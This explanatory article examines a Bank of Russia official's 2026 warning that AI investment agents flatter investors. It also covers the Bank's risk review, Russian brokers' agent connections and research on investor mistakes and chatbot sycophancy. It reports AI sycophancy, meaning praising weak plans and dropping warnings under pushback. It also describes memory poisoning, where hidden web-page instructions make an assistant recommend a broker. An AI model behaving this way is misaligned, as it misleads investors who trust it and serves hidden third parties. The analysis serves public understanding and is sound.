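# The Bank of Russia's warning that AI agents flatter investors

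## What Mamuta said, and to whom

On 8 October 2026 Mikhail Mamuta, a deputy chairman of the Bank of Russia, the country's central bank, warned private investors about AI agents. These programs run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and can advise people on investments and in some cases trade for them. Mamuta said that an agent adapts to the investor and in time begins to flatter them, and that the investor then stops thinking critically. He urged people to be more careful about trusting such programs and to make investment decisions themselves.

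He was speaking in Moscow at an investment forum organised by Sber, Russia's largest bank. The issue already affected part of the audience. Three days before the forum, Южный федеральный's *Экономист Абрамова рассказала, можно ли доверять ИИ анализ акций* (2026) reported that clients of some banks could connect an AI agent to a brokerage account and choose what it may do there.

### The statement

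The fullest account is *В ЦБ уточнили главный недостаток ИИ-агентов при планировании инвестиций* (2026), which the business daily Kommersant published online at 14:06 that day. Its reporter quoted some of Mamuta's remarks and paraphrased others, and the difference matters in a few places.

Kommersant first paraphrases Mamuta as saying that the AI adjusts to the investor and over time starts to flatter, and that this is the main flaw of agents in investment planning. Mamuta may well have called it the main flaw, but none of the quoted sentences include that claim. They also describe the investor's trust, rather than the flattery, as growing over time.

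Mamuta describes a person who brings a plan to the model. In his imitation, the model replies, "You've thought it all out brilliantly, this is an excellent scenario." The person takes this flattery as proof of being clever and relies on the recommendation more and more blindly. Feeling clever can increase that reliance if the recommendation is largely the investor's own idea, returned with approval, because trusting the model then amounts to trusting oneself. The investor then believes they have a second opinion when they don't.

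This account contains two claims, that models praise weak plans and that praise makes people check less. Either could be true without the other. For example, a model might flatter users who discount the praise, as most shoppers discount a sales assistant's compliments.

Mamuta also said that he does not believe in ideal AI agents, because they are as imperfect as people. This supports his advice less than his point about flattery does. If an agent errs about as often as a person, that alone is no reason to prefer the person's judgement, and a frightened investor in a falling market might even do better with the agent. The case for investors making the decision themselves must rest on another reason, perhaps that agents flatter them or that investors bear the loss.

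He went on to say that most investors still consult various agents and then choose the option that suits them best. Kommersant reported no survey to support "most". Taken literally, the claim would cover many millions of people, a good number of whom have probably never asked a chatbot about a share. He may have meant most of those who use AI to plan their investments. In the paraphrase, he neither recommends this habit nor objects to it.

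Mamuta advised people to be more careful in trusting AI and to make investment decisions themselves. He allowed an exception for simple, routine operations that people understand and that come to be repeated many times. Kommersant quoted him as saying it is "probably" possible to delegate the trade in such cases, so long as the person understands why and how it is happening. He said this would save time.

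An investor who has an agent buy the same bond fund every payday would fit the exception, because she chose the fund and knows why she buys it, and the agent only saves her a few minutes. An agent that picked a new share for her each week would not fit, even if every purchase were tiny, because she would not know the reason for any given trade. Mamuta's condition concerns what the investor understands and, at least in the words Kommersant printed, does not depend on the amount of money.

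### How other outlets reported it

Less than half an hour later, the news site Lenta.ru published its own version, *В Банке России предупредили об опасности ИИ-инвестиций* (2026). It credits Kommersant and links to it, so it is not independent evidence of the speech. The message had already changed in the retelling. Lenta.ru says the agent worms its way into the investor's trust, which sounds more sinister than a program adapting to its user. It calls consulting several agents an "acceptable" method, which is close to endorsing what had only been described. It also changes the decisions that people should keep to those on "important and non-obvious" matters.

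None of this wording is in Kommersant's text, and the last change alters the advice. Someone who read only Lenta.ru could conclude that Mamuta was content to let a machine make unimportant decisions. Lenta kept his remark that the operations should be simple and understandable, but dropped his main condition, that the investor know why and how each trade happens.

The business daily Vedomosti had its own correspondent covering the speech. According to the summary of its article *ЦБ рекомендовал с осторожностью полагаться на ИИ при принятии инвестрешений* (2026), Mamuta urged investors to delegate decisions to AI consciously and cautiously, and warned of bad consequences if they do not. This supports Kommersant's account of a call for caution. But Kommersant reports him saying that people should hold on to their decisions and may hand over some routine trades, while in Vedomosti's summary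 people will delegate and should take care how they do it. He could easily have said both in the same speech. Kommersant remains the source for his exact words about flattery.

In its headline, Vedomosti also describes the central bank as "recommending" caution, which makes the remark sound more official than it was. The Bank of Russia issues formal recommendations by publishing letters to the firms it supervises. Mamuta was giving non-binding advice at a conference.

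Mamuta does not seem to have offered evidence that AI agents flatter investors. Kommersant's report gives no figures for how often they do so or how much investors have lost as a result. It does not name a product, so it is unclear whether he meant general chatbots, the tools that Russian brokers offer, or both. It mentions no existing or planned rule. Lenta's retelling adds nothing on these points. The claim is an experienced official's judgement; it seems plausible, and researchers can test whether the pattern exists.

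### The forum, the Bank and the investors

The forum's title, "Настоящее — будущее", plays on a Russian word that means both "present" and "real". It took place at GES-2, a former power station in Moscow that is now an arts centre. SberInvestments, Sber's investment business, organised the event, and 80 people spoke, according to Коммерсантъ's *Капитал на перспективу* (2026). The article lists Ivan Chebeskov, a deputy finance minister, and Vladimir Chistyukhin, a first deputy chairman of the Bank of Russia, among the speakers. It is paid partner material with photographs from Sber's press office, so it is a fair guide to how Sber wanted people to see the event.

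The hosts were much warmer about AI than Mamuta was. Herman Gref, Sber's chief executive, said investors in 2026 were better informed than four years earlier, more seasoned by difficult periods and using AI. Kirill Tsarev, his first deputy, had promoted the event in August by claiming that AI helps people make considered decisions many times faster. Sеменов (2026) quoted him in *В Москве пройдет масштабная конференция об инвестициях*, a preview in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, and listed sessions on AI in managing capital, algorithmic trading, risk management and client service. Mamuta's warning concerns whether such decisions are in fact considered, since a flattered investor may decide faster but with less thought.

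Mamuta's employer, the Bank of Russia, has unusually wide powers for a central bank. Besides setting the key interest rate and issuing the rouble, it has since 2013 supervised nearly the whole financial industry, including brokers, stock exchanges, insurers, private pension funds and microlenders. A Russian broker that lets clients connect agents to their accounts therefore works under the Bank's licence, but the developer of a general chatbot that people ask about shares usually does not. The Bank can give orders to the broker, while a public warning may be its most direct way to reach the chatbot's users.

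From the mid-2010s, Mamuta headed the Bank's service for consumer protection and financial inclusion, which deals with complaints against financial firms and promotes financial literacy. That background fits his focus on the individual customer's state of mind rather than the stability of the market.

Mamuta does not oppose the technology. In November he disclosed that the Bank had run an experiment in which AI agents traded on an exchange with real money, according to *ЦБ провел эксперимент торгов на бирже с помощью ИИ-агентов на реальных деньгах* (2026), a report by the business news agency ПРАЙМ (Prime). Eight days later he said that a banking AI assistant was in the final stage of development, according to ПРАЙМ's *Банковский ИИ-помощник находится на завершающем этапе, заявил Мамута* (2026).

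He was addressing a large public. The Moscow Exchange counted about 35 million people with brokerage accounts at the end of 2024, roughly one in four residents of Russia. Most of the accounts hold little or nothing, so the figure overstates the number of active investors, but it does show how many people could buy a share with a few taps. Many of them have never experienced a serious loss. Tsarev had made a similar observation more cheerfully in August, when he said in Семенов's preview of the forum that investment products were no longer a niche and were now open to a wide public.

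### Assistants, agents and sycophancy

Mamuta used the word "agent" for two kinds of program, as Russian officials often do. An AI assistant answers questions and gives advice but does not act on an account. An AI agent can take steps itself, such as placing an order with a broker. Mamuta's complaint about flattery concerns conversation, so it applies equally to both, but his remarks on delegating trades make sense only for agents.

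The Bank distinguished assistants from agents more carefully in its Financial Stability Review, published two months after the forum. ПРАЙМ's *ЦБ назвал риски от использования ИИ для потребителей финуслуг* (2026) quotes the Bank as saying that general-purpose assistants do not always check whether a recommendation fits the client's investment profile, can give false information, and bear no responsibility for the consequences. On the move to agents, the Bank also asked who is responsible for what an agent does and whether the present rules are enough.

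Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for what Mamuta called flattery: a model tells users what pleases them, or agrees with them, at the expense of accuracy. Flattery suggests a motive, but the research term describes only a pattern in a model's answers, whatever the cause.

Suppose Anna has saved a million roubles and asks an AI assistant about her plan to put all of it into the shares of one steelmaker, which have been rising for a year. A sycophantic assistant would congratulate her on her research and nerve, and add some reasons why steel may keep rising. A more accurate assistant would grant that the company may be a good one but object to investing all her savings in it. If the share price halved, she would lose 500,000 roubles, compared with 50,000 if she had invested only a tenth of her savings. A careful adviser would also ask when she needs the money and how large a loss she could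 bear. The match between a recommendation and a client's goals, means and tolerance for loss is called suitability, which is what the Bank had in mind when it wrote of the client's investment profile.

One friendly answer does not prove sycophancy. Praise is correct if the plan is sound, and a model that recommended the steelmaker to everybody would be wrong about investing rather than sycophantic. A researcher can test for sycophancy by keeping the plan the same and changing the opinion that comes with it. Suppose Anna presents the same plan as her brother-in-law's and adds that she thinks it is foolish. If the assistant now warns against putting everything into one share, its earlier praise depended mostly on her opinion rather than on the plan.

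After talking to an assistant, Anna still has to open her broker's app and place the order herself, and she may change her mind before she does. An agent with full access to her account could buy the shares before the conversation is over. An agent with narrower rights could only prepare the order and wait for her to confirm it.

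## The Bank of Russia's case for caution

Mamuta gave his warning in a few sentences and left his listeners to fill in much of the reasoning. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. AI models tend to please their users, including users with weak plans. This is a claim of fact, and researchers can test it.
2. Investors check advice less carefully once a model has pleased them. This is also a claim of fact. An experiment can compare people who receive advice with praise and people who receive the same advice without it.
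3. Investors who check advice less make worse trades. Evidence can test this too, but it takes many trades to tell poor judgement from bad luck.
4. Investors should therefore make the decisions themselves. This is a recommendation. Evidence alone cannot settle it, because it depends partly on who ought to carry the risk.

Kommersant attributes the claims about flattery and blind trust to Mamuta himself. The claim about bad trades most closely matches Vedomosti's summary, in which he expected careless delegation to have bad consequences.

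That claim is not obvious, because an investor who checks advice will also reject some good advice. Suppose an assistant makes 100 recommendations, of which 20 are bad. Each bad one loses the investor 10,000 roubles and each good one earns her 2,000. If she checks them all, she rejects half of the bad ones and a tenth of the good ones. She avoids 100,000 roubles of losses and misses 16,000 of gains, so checking leaves her 84,000 roubles better off. But if only two of the 100 are bad and she rejects the same proportions, she avoids 10,000 roubles of losses and misses nearly 20,000 of gains. An investor with a very accurate assistant could therefore do better by not checking at all.

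The Bank's argument is strongest for mistakes that come from flattery. An investor has some chance of noticing an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong dividend. But a flattering model approves the plan she brought instead of raising the objection she needs, so it goes wrong when she is already wrong. She is unlikely to catch that mistake because she made it herself, and in the arithmetic above she would reject far fewer than half of the bad recommendations.

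This makes the recommendation harder to defend. In Mamuta's example the plan is the investor's own, so making the decision herself would not protect her from it. His advice works better if it means she should weigh the reasons for and against the plan and ignore the model's praise. A simpler argument for the recommendation is that she bears the loss. If the developer owes her nothing when the assistant's advice fails, she has a reason to keep the final say even if the assistant is usually right.

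### Mamuta's remarks in July

Three months before the forum, Mamuta had sounded much less alarmed about people relying on AI. ПРАЙМ reported his remarks of 2 July 2026 at the Financial Congress, the Bank of Russia's conference in St Petersburg. He said customers currently look first for the service they need, and banks then appeal to their emotions to keep them longer. In future, people might well pay less attention to choosing a bank and trust their AI helpers more. He said trust in AI was growing around the world.

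He attached two conditions. The central bank would watch for anyone using the new technology to manipulate people's choices, and people had to be sure that their own helpers worked in their interests.

He treated delegation as likely, and as tolerable under supervision. Choosing a bank is less risky than choosing a share. State insurance covers deposits up to a limit, and a customer who dislikes the bank can leave, but nobody refunds a person who bought shares at the wrong time. That may explain some of the difference in tone.

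In July Mamuta was also worried about a different danger, manipulation, which would make a helper serve someone else, such as a bank that pays for new customers. The agent he described in October serves the investor, but too eagerly. An assistant that carries no advertising and earns no commission can still tell Anna that her plan for the steelmaker is brilliant. That assistant would meet Mamuta's July condition if "interests" means what customers want to hear, but not if it means what is good for them. He surely intended the second meaning, though the Bank would need to spell that out before it could hold a developer to it.

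### The Financial Stability Review

The Bank made a broader case on 4 December 2026 in its Financial Stability Review for the second and third quarters of the year. The Review describes threats to the financial system as a whole, a wider subject than the protection of individual customers. Philipp Gabunia, another deputy chairman, and Elizaveta Danilova, who heads the financial stability department, were due to present it instead of Mamuta, according to the Bank of Russia's *4 декабря в 15:00 состоится пресс-конференция по Обзору финансовой стабильности* (2026).

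The previous edition, the Bank of Russia's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) for the winter half-year, had a special section on the risks from investment in AI. The Bank returned to that subject in December and, ПРАЙМ reported, did not rule out that an AI bubble would burst. It also warned that advanced models make complex cyberattacks cheaper but, according to ПРАЙМ, noted that AI can help detect and repel them. The passage relevant to Mamuta's warning is about AI guiding people's money.

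The fullest account of the Bank of Russia's warning is RIA Novosti's *ЦБ перечислил риски использования ИИ для потребителей финуслуг* (2026). The Bank starts by observing that people, including private investors, increasingly use AI to make financial decisions. RIA Novosti quotes no survey figures from the Review to support this, but two Russian surveys from the preceding weeks give an idea of the scale.

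A survey by the research company Frank RG and the investment arm of VTB, a large state bank, found that 63.4% of investors already used AI in investing, as Миронов (2026) reported in *Инвесторы стали чаще использовать ИИ для анализа рынка*. This gives some support to Mamuta's remark that most investors consult AI, but it doesn't show that they consult several agents. The survey also found that 19% were ready to hand an AI their whole portfolio.

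The pollster VCIOM surveyed Russians in general and found them far more wary. Only 9% were ready to turn to AI for important financial decisions, and 67% thought they managed their money better than a neural network would, according to Кашеварова's *Опрос: меньше 10% россиян готовы доверять важные финансовые решения ИИ* (2026). Twenty-three percent would use AI to choose banking products, the kind of choice Mamuta had discussed in July.

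The two surveys are compatible, because investors are not representative of all Russians and asking a chatbot for market news is a much smaller step than letting it settle an important decision. If people act as they told VCIOM, most Russians are already as wary as Mamuta would like. But his warning is about what happens to people after they start using an agent, which a survey of intentions cannot measure.

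### Investors who act alike

The Bank names three possible consequences of the wide use of AI in financial decisions. The first is that investors may act alike and concentrate their holdings. A small number of companies develop the models and train them on similar data, so different models may make the same recommendations. The Bank expects this to tilt portfolios towards American shares, technology companies and the assets traded most in recent months. It adds that if many agents react the same way to the same signals, prices may swing more when markets are under stress.

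The Bank's concern would apply even if the models were no worse than people at choosing shares. Unrelated mistakes largely cancel out in the price, because some investors buy too much of a share while others sell too much, but shared mistakes do not. If each investor's error has a typical size *s* and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average error of *n* investors has a typical size of *s* × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). For 10,000 investors, this is a hundredth of *s* if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and about half of *s* if ρ is 0.25. In the second case, adding more investors hardly reduces it.

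Agents that trade by themselves could speed this up. If thousands of them hold the same share and each sells after a 5% fall, they will all sell at once, which pushes the price down further and may trigger other agents with a limit of 10%. Human investors panic together too, but some are asleep or at work, and a few will think the share has become cheap.

The Bank says all this may happen, and neither RIA Novosti nor Interfax quotes an estimate of how much AI agents trade in Russia. In Interfax's *ЦБ назвал связанные с ИИ риски в полной мере актуальными и для финрынка РФ* (2026), the Bank acknowledges that limited access to the securities of foreign AI companies softens the direct effect of a fall in their prices on Russian investors, although a global shock could still reach the economy indirectly. Russian clients who cannot easily buy American technology shares will not crowd into them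 on a chatbot's advice, but they could still tilt towards recently popular shares on the Moscow Exchange.

### Advice that does not fit the client

The Bank's consumer-protection complaints are that general-purpose assistants may give unsuitable or false advice and are not accountable for it. These complaints do not depend on flattery. Suppose Anna asks which bonds pay the most, without mentioning any plan, and the assistant lists several long-dated bonds from financially weak companies. The list may be accurate and its tone neutral. But if she needs the money in March for a deposit on a flat, the advice is bad, and the assistant could have learned about the deposit with one question.

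The lack of responsibility for losses supports the Bank's recommendation even if its claims about flattery are wrong, because an investor who cannot recover a loss from anyone has good reason to examine the advice closely. The Bank questions whether present rules are enough for agents, but it proposes no new ones in the passages that the news agencies quote.

### Hidden advertising, planted instructions and fraud

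The Bank's remaining concern is that other people may use an assistant for their own purposes. Some developers have begun to put advertising into AI assistants, and the Bank sees a risk that this will promote financial products covertly. Users can easily recognise a banner advertisement beside a list of deposits, but they will find it much harder to tell why an assistant mentioned one bank before another in a friendly answer, particularly if they have come to think the assistant is on their side.

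The Bank also reports that people have tried to influence assistants' recommendations, including on financial matters, by placing hidden instructions in the assistants' memory. Many assistants keep notes about a user between conversations. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the assistant can read text on the page that the user does not notice. If the text contains an instruction to remember a certain broker as trustworthy, and the assistant stores this as though the user had said it, the assistant may recommend the broker weeks later, when the user has no reason to connect the advice with the page.

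This is close to the manipulation of choice that Mamuta promised in July to watch for. RIA Novosti's account does not include how many such attempts were made or succeeded, so it establishes that the method exists but not that it is common.

The Bank says AI makes fraud less work, because a swindler who once had to write to each victim can now have a program conduct thousands of conversations at once. It cites American complaints of investment fraud that mention AI, with losses of more than $630 million in 2025. This is the only figure on consumer harm in RIA Novosti's account, and it excludes unreported fraud and losses from poor AI advice where no fraud was involved.

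### Where the Review goes further than the warning

The passages that RIA Novosti and Interfax quote from the Review do not mention flattery or investors losing their critical thinking, so they do not directly support Mamuta's central claim, and the Bank's wider case for caution could stand without it. The Bank may still agree with him but have seen flattery as a matter for consumer education rather than financial stability.

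A flattering assistant adjusts its advice too much to the investor's opinions, so people with different opinions would probably receive different advice. But the Bank's concern about investors acting alike is that they all receive much the same advice. Both could be true of one model if it approves the plans that people bring to it and gives a standard list to those who arrive without one. Flattery can also make investors act more alike when most of them already have the same idea, such as buying a particular share, because the assistant will encourage them all to do it.

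The dangers in the Review are also harder for an individual to avoid. Mamuta's advice to think critically and decide for oneself may help an investor resist praise, which she can see, but it does little against hidden instructions. It also cannot prevent crowding, because many careful investors may each have a sensible reason to buy the same share and together drive its price too high. Those problems call for action by developers, brokers or the regulator. According to Interfax, the Bank said in the Review that the risks to consumers were fully relevant to the Russian market and that it would keep monitoring them. It has also sent financial firms non-binding recommendations on their use of AI.

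## The case for letting agents advise and trade

Brokers supervised by the Bank of Russia were already connecting AI agents to clients' accounts while the Bank was explaining its reasons for caution. T-Investments, BCS and Finam all began allowing third-party agents within about a month, according to BFM.ru's *За последний месяц сразу три российских брокера разрешили инвесторам использовать ИИ* (11 September 2026). Clients use their own AI program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, through a connection the broker provides.

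The argument for letting agents advise and trade is that they could still be better than the alternatives, even if they sometimes flatter investors. Mamuta did not make this comparison. Investors who decide for themselves make expensive mistakes, and human advisers also tell clients what they want to hear.

### What a connection allows

BCS launched its service on 27 August. According to ПРАЙМ, the investor creates a digital key in her BCS account and enters it in the settings of her AI program, along with the address of BCS's server. The program then connects to the server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI programs to outside data and services. She sets this up once and writes no code.

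Anna chooses what the key permits when she creates it. A read-only key lets the AI program show her portfolio, market prices and open orders. A trading key also lets it create, change and cancel orders, but she must confirm each action. She could ask for ten shares in her steelmaker, check the order in the chat and approve it without opening her broker's app. ПРАЙМ describes the confirmation as coming before the order reaches BCS, so the safeguard seems to depend at least partly on the AI program asking her.

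T-Investments opened its service to all clients on 10 September, regardless of investor status. The technology news site CNews reported that clients can set an agent's access anywhere from reading data to carrying out orders. A client can tell the agent to watch a share and buy it once it reaches a chosen price, according to Вести's *Т-банк разрешил клиентам торговать на бирже с помощью ИИ* (2026). That task would probably fit Mamuta's exception for simple operations, since the client picks both the share and the price. The central bank's usual restrictions still apply, including tests for inexperienced investors and limits on trading with borrowed money.

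Finam's trading interface allows much the same. Glama's *Finam MCP Server*, an unofficial connector that a programmer built for demonstration, can read account and market data and create and cancel orders.

Some foreign brokers set different limits on agents. Sikder (2026), in *Freedom24 Brings AI Access to Tradernet as ThinkMarkets, cTrader Adopt MCP*, reported that ThinkMarkets lets AI programs trade but not make deposits or withdrawals. An agent that malfunctions there could lose a client's money in the market but could not send it to a stranger. Interactive Brokers, an American firm, goes further than BCS and offers autonomous trading on criteria the client sets, inside a separate section of the account (*AI That Understands Your Portfolio*). A client who puts a tenth of her money in that section limits her possible losses from the agent's trades without having to approve each one.

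On the day Mamuta spoke at its forum, Sber announced that SberInvestments would open accounts to outside agents in stages from 2027. CNews quoted Sber as saying it wanted to give people tools that only large companies used to have, and to let them choose the AI helper they were used to. The tools include analysis of a client's past trades and automation of strategies the client has chosen.

So far, many clients may be using the connections mainly to look up information. About 31% of the requests that outside AI programs sent to BCS concerned work with clients' brokerage accounts, according to figures CNews published in October. This is a share of requests, not of people or trades, and one conversation can generate several.

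### The mistakes investors make alone

The best-known evidence on private investors comes from *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), in which the economists Brad Barber and Terrance Odean used a large American discount broker's records to follow 66,465 households from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year. After costs, the average household earned 16.4%, and the fifth that traded most earned 11.4%. Over six years, $10,000 would have grown to about $26,900 at the market's rate and $19,100 at the busiest traders' rate.

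Before costs, households that traded often earned about the same as those that traded rarely. The frequent traders therefore earned less after costs mainly because they paid for trades that gained them nothing, not because they chose much worse shares. Commissions have fallen a great deal since the 1990s, so frequent trading should cost less today.

Barber and Odean attribute the excess trading to overconfidence. In *Boys Will Be Boys* (2001), they compared men with women because psychologists had found men more overconfident about subjects such as finance. Men traded 45% more than women, and trading cut men's returns by 2.65 percentage points a year, compared with 1.72 for women.

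Investors also tend to sell the wrong shares. In *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?* (1998), Odean examined 10,000 accounts and found that, on days when investors sold something, they sold 14.8% of the shares they held at a gain and 9.8% of those they held at a loss. Over the next year, the winners they sold outperformed the losers they kept by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Many presumably kept the losers to avoid admitting a mistake.

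A program that follows a written rule will sell a losing share as readily as a winning one. Anna could instruct an agent to keep each company's shares below a tenth of her portfolio and to trade only once a quarter. Those rules would prevent the heavy trading and the bet on a single steelmaker, provided she didn't change them when steel was rising.

But the connections that Russian brokers offer also let an agent carry out whatever the client asks. If Anna wants to sell her winners and buy more steel, an agent that goes along with her will help her do it sooner. Human error is an argument for agents that hold investors to a sensible rule or question a bad order. It is a much weaker argument for agents that agree with the investor, the kind Mamuta described.

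Online trading made it easier to trade, but investors who switched to it did worse afterwards. In *Online Investors* (2002), Barber and Odean studied 1,607 people who moved from telephone to online trading in the 1990s. Before the switch, they beat the market by more than two percentage points a year. Afterwards, they traded more often and more speculatively, and trailed the market by more than three points a year. Some of the drop was probably good luck running out, since people tended to switch after an unusually successful period. Even so, trading by chat takes even less effort, and a broker that expects it to make clients more disciplined should be able to show why the result would differ.

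### Human advisers also please their clients

An investor who doubts her own judgement could hire an adviser. *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), an audit study by Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar, examined whether advisers correct their clients' mistakes. The researchers trained people to pose as clients and sent them on 284 visits to financial advisers in the Boston area.

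Each supposed client presented one of four portfolios. One was a return-chasing portfolio, with much of the money in an industry that had recently done well. Another held a large amount of one company's shares. A third was already sensible, with a diversified set of cheap index funds, which track the market. The last was all in cash and served as a comparison. Because the researchers assigned the portfolios, they could see how the same sort of adviser responded to different starting beliefs.

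The advisers tended to support chasing returns, which gives a client reasons to keep buying and selling. They were much less supportive of the client with index funds, who had made no mistake. They recommended actively managed funds, whose managers choose the investments and charge more for it, in nearly half of the visits, and index funds in fewer than one in ten.

This weakens the assumption that a person would give Anna the honest objection that a chatbot withholds. The advisers did, however, argue against the large holding in one company, because a client who sells such shares has money to put into the funds an adviser offers. An adviser in Boston would probably have told Anna not to put everything into steel, and then sold her an expensive fund.

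An AI assistant that earns no commission lacks the adviser's reasons to recommend the fund and to talk her out of the steelmaker. The assistant therefore does better on cost, but the human may well do better on the mistake that worries Mamuta. The study is old and covers one American city, and its advisers were mostly selling products. An adviser who charges by the hour has less to gain from either recommendation.

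Without an AI assistant, most people would have no financial adviser. Only about 9% of British adults receive regulated financial advice, according to 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. People with small savings are the least likely to find an adviser worth the fee, and a chatbot that is right more often than they are could help them considerably.

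### How accurate the advice is

The accuracy of chatbots became news in Russia on 20 September 2026, when the marketing news site Sostav published *ИИ не прошел проверку на финансовую грамотность* (2026). Its subheading stated that chatbots were wrong in 99% of cases involving complex calculations. The results came from *Artificial Authority* (2026), by the British technology company Saturn, and reached Sostav through the Financial Times. The British trade publication Professional Adviser had covered them six days earlier in *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026).

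The 99% figure came from the worst models on the harder questions. The average was 88% on those questions and 57% on all questions. Sostav gave both averages in its text but presented the worst case as the general one in its subheading.

*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes the method most fully. Saturn asked each of 18 models 121 questions, five times per question, and collected more than 10,000 answers. It left one retired model out of the headline figures. The questions covered debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions, inheritance tax and retirement. The hard ones combined several tax rules and required precise figures.

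| Saturn's test | Wrong or incomplete answers |
|---|---|
| All questions, average | 57% |
| Easiest questions, average | 46% |
| Hard questions, average | 88% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Best model (Claude Opus 5 with reasoning) | 39% |
| Best model, hard questions | 67% |

Saturn passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so an otherwise correct answer that left out one deadline counted as a failure. More than half of the failures were omissions. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or roughly 3.5% of all answers.

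Those rarer errors can be very expensive. One model's mistake about a pension rule could have cost the user £17,500 in tax, 金融界 reported. Another answer included a made-up rule that people can stop repaying a student loan by moving abroad. According to Randall, the models' wrong answers sounded as fluent and authoritative as the right ones, so the user had no sign that an answer needed checking.

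The test is good evidence against acting on a chatbot's answer to a complicated tax question, but weaker evidence about Mamuta's subject, because most of the questions were about British rules rather than whether an investment plan was sensible. Randall gives no score for human advisers on the same questions, and some advisers would surely miss a deadline too. Saturn also has an interest in the result because it sells AI tools to more than 750 advice firms, which compete with free chatbots for the public's trust.

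Research on investment advice is more favourable, though mixed. In *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice* (2023), Christian Fieberg, Lars Hornuf and David Streich found that GPT-4, since replaced by much stronger models, suggested portfolios that suited an investor's tolerance for risk. The portfolios' past risk-adjusted returns matched those of a professionally managed one. But the suggestions hardly changed with how soon the investor needed the money, a mistake that would hurt Anna if she were saving for a flat. The Bank of Russia also judged the agents' advice good in its own trading experiment.

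The title of King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* states the main finding of a study in which Ylva Baeckström and Roman Matkovskyy compared human and AI advice. They warn against assuming that cautious advice is suitable, and against treating AI advice as one product, since a model's average recommendation can hide poor advice to a particular client. They prefer to have AI write a first draft that a qualified professional can challenge or override. Most of the clients in the study were wealthy and hypothetical, so the results may not carry over to someone investing her first salary.

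The quality of advice also depends on who asks. In research that MIT Sloan describes, a language model recommended lower saving rates to people who had never used AI for financial advice than to people who had. Following the advice would have left the newcomers with almost $100,000 (6%) less at age 60. Both groups used AI, so the gap does not show that the newcomers would have done better without it. Part of the gap arose because people asked about different things, and a broker could reduce that part by having its assistant ask every client the same opening questions.

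### Levels of trust and Know Your Agent

The industry's answer to such errors is to extend an agent's powers gradually. Vedomosti reported on 20 October 2026 that participants in a session on personal capital in the "agent economy" had proposed five levels of trust in agents and a concept they called Know Your Agent.

Under levels of trust, an agent should need stronger evidence of reliability before it receives more power. Roman Kalinkin, a financial expert, had outlined a shorter version in September. In Life.ru's *Россиян предупредили о рисках передачи ИИ управления брокерским счётом* (2026), he advised investors to start with an agent that only analyses information and suggests actions, and then let it prepare orders for a person to confirm. He would consider full automation only after long testing, with a cap on each trade and on the total sum, and a way to cut off access at once.

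Kalinkin accepts much of the case for agents. He is more concerned that AI may misunderstand the task, work from wrong data or miss a sudden change in the market than that it will trade worse than a person.

Know Your Agent adapts "know your customer", the rule that banks must establish who their clients are. Under it, a broker would establish which program is sending an order, who operates it, which client it acts for and what that client has allowed. The broker could then block an impostor or an agent that exceeded its permissions, and could trace a bad trade afterwards. Vedomosti noted in September that questions of responsibility and trust remained open after T-Investments' launch, and such a record would help with both.

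Neither idea deals directly with flattery. A broker can verify an agent's identity and permissions while the agent praises a foolish plan. Levels of trust could make the problem worse if the client decides when to promote the agent, because an agent that pleases her will seem to deserve more power. They would work better if promotion depended on a record that her liking for the agent could not easily distort, such as how often it objected to orders that later lost money, compared with how often it objected to orders that did well.

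### Who gains from more trading

Most of the people making this case stand to earn from it. Brokers commonly charge a commission on each trade, so a service that makes trading easier can raise their income even if it lowers their clients' returns. Sber, which promotes agents, is both a bank and an AI developer. T-Investments has added portfolio analysis with Yandex's assistant, a second way to bring AI into clients' decisions, according to CNews' *«Т-Банк Инвестиции» добавили «Алису AI» для анализа инвестиционного портфеля* (2026).

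That interest does not refute the argument, and brokers also lose business when clients lose their savings. But it is a reason to ask brokers for evidence. They hold the same kind of records that Barber and Odean used, and could compare how often clients traded and how much they earned, net of costs, before and after connecting an agent. Clients who choose to connect one are probably already keener traders, so the fairest test would offer the connection to a random half of those who ask for it and make the rest wait a few months.

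## Do AI models flatter people about their investments?

Mamuta's warning starts from the claim that AI agents approve of investors' plans whether or not the plans are good. Researchers have found some version of this in almost every model they have tested, at rates from nearly zero to almost half of answers. Few of the tests involve money. The most direct test suggests that models cope fairly well when a user argues with them, but much worse when they are given information about what the user already believes.

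### Four kinds of flattery

Mamuta imitated flattery in the form of praise, as when Anna describes her plan to put her savings into one steelmaker and the assistant calls it brilliant. An assistant can also flatter her without compliments by agreeing with a view she has stated. For example, she says she expects steel to keep rising and asks for a forecast, and the assistant gives one that matches hers. It can give way under challenge, warning her against holding a single company's shares and then dropping the warning when she objects without a new argument. It can also accept a faulty premise, for instance if she asks which broker charges least for the purchase and it compares commissions without mentioning the risk.

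A model can do one of these without the others, so researchers measure them separately. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three of the best-known tests. In SycEval, a model answers questions in mathematics and medicine, and researchers then dispute its answers with increasingly forceful objections. Yang and colleagues measured how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. In a test by Ethan Perez and colleagues, an imaginary user gives a life story and some opinions, then asks a question with two possible answers. The score is how often the model picks the answer that fits the user's opinions.

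The third test, ELEPHANT, covers praise and faulty premises. Models respond to thousands of requests for personal advice, including posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Another model then checks whether each response comforts the person asking, avoids giving clear guidance or accepts the person's framing.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), labelled each user's claim before judging the answers. It counted agreement against a model only if the claim called for correction or doubt, because agreeing with a sound plan is not flattery. An AI grader applied this rule and matched the majority verdict of three human judges on 92% of 299 answers.

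By that standard, praise alone does little damage. An assistant could tell Anna she has researched the company well and then advise her to buy a tenth as much.

### How training can produce flattery

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests with suitable answers. In preference training, it learns which answers people like. Most researchers have looked for the source of flattery in this last stage.

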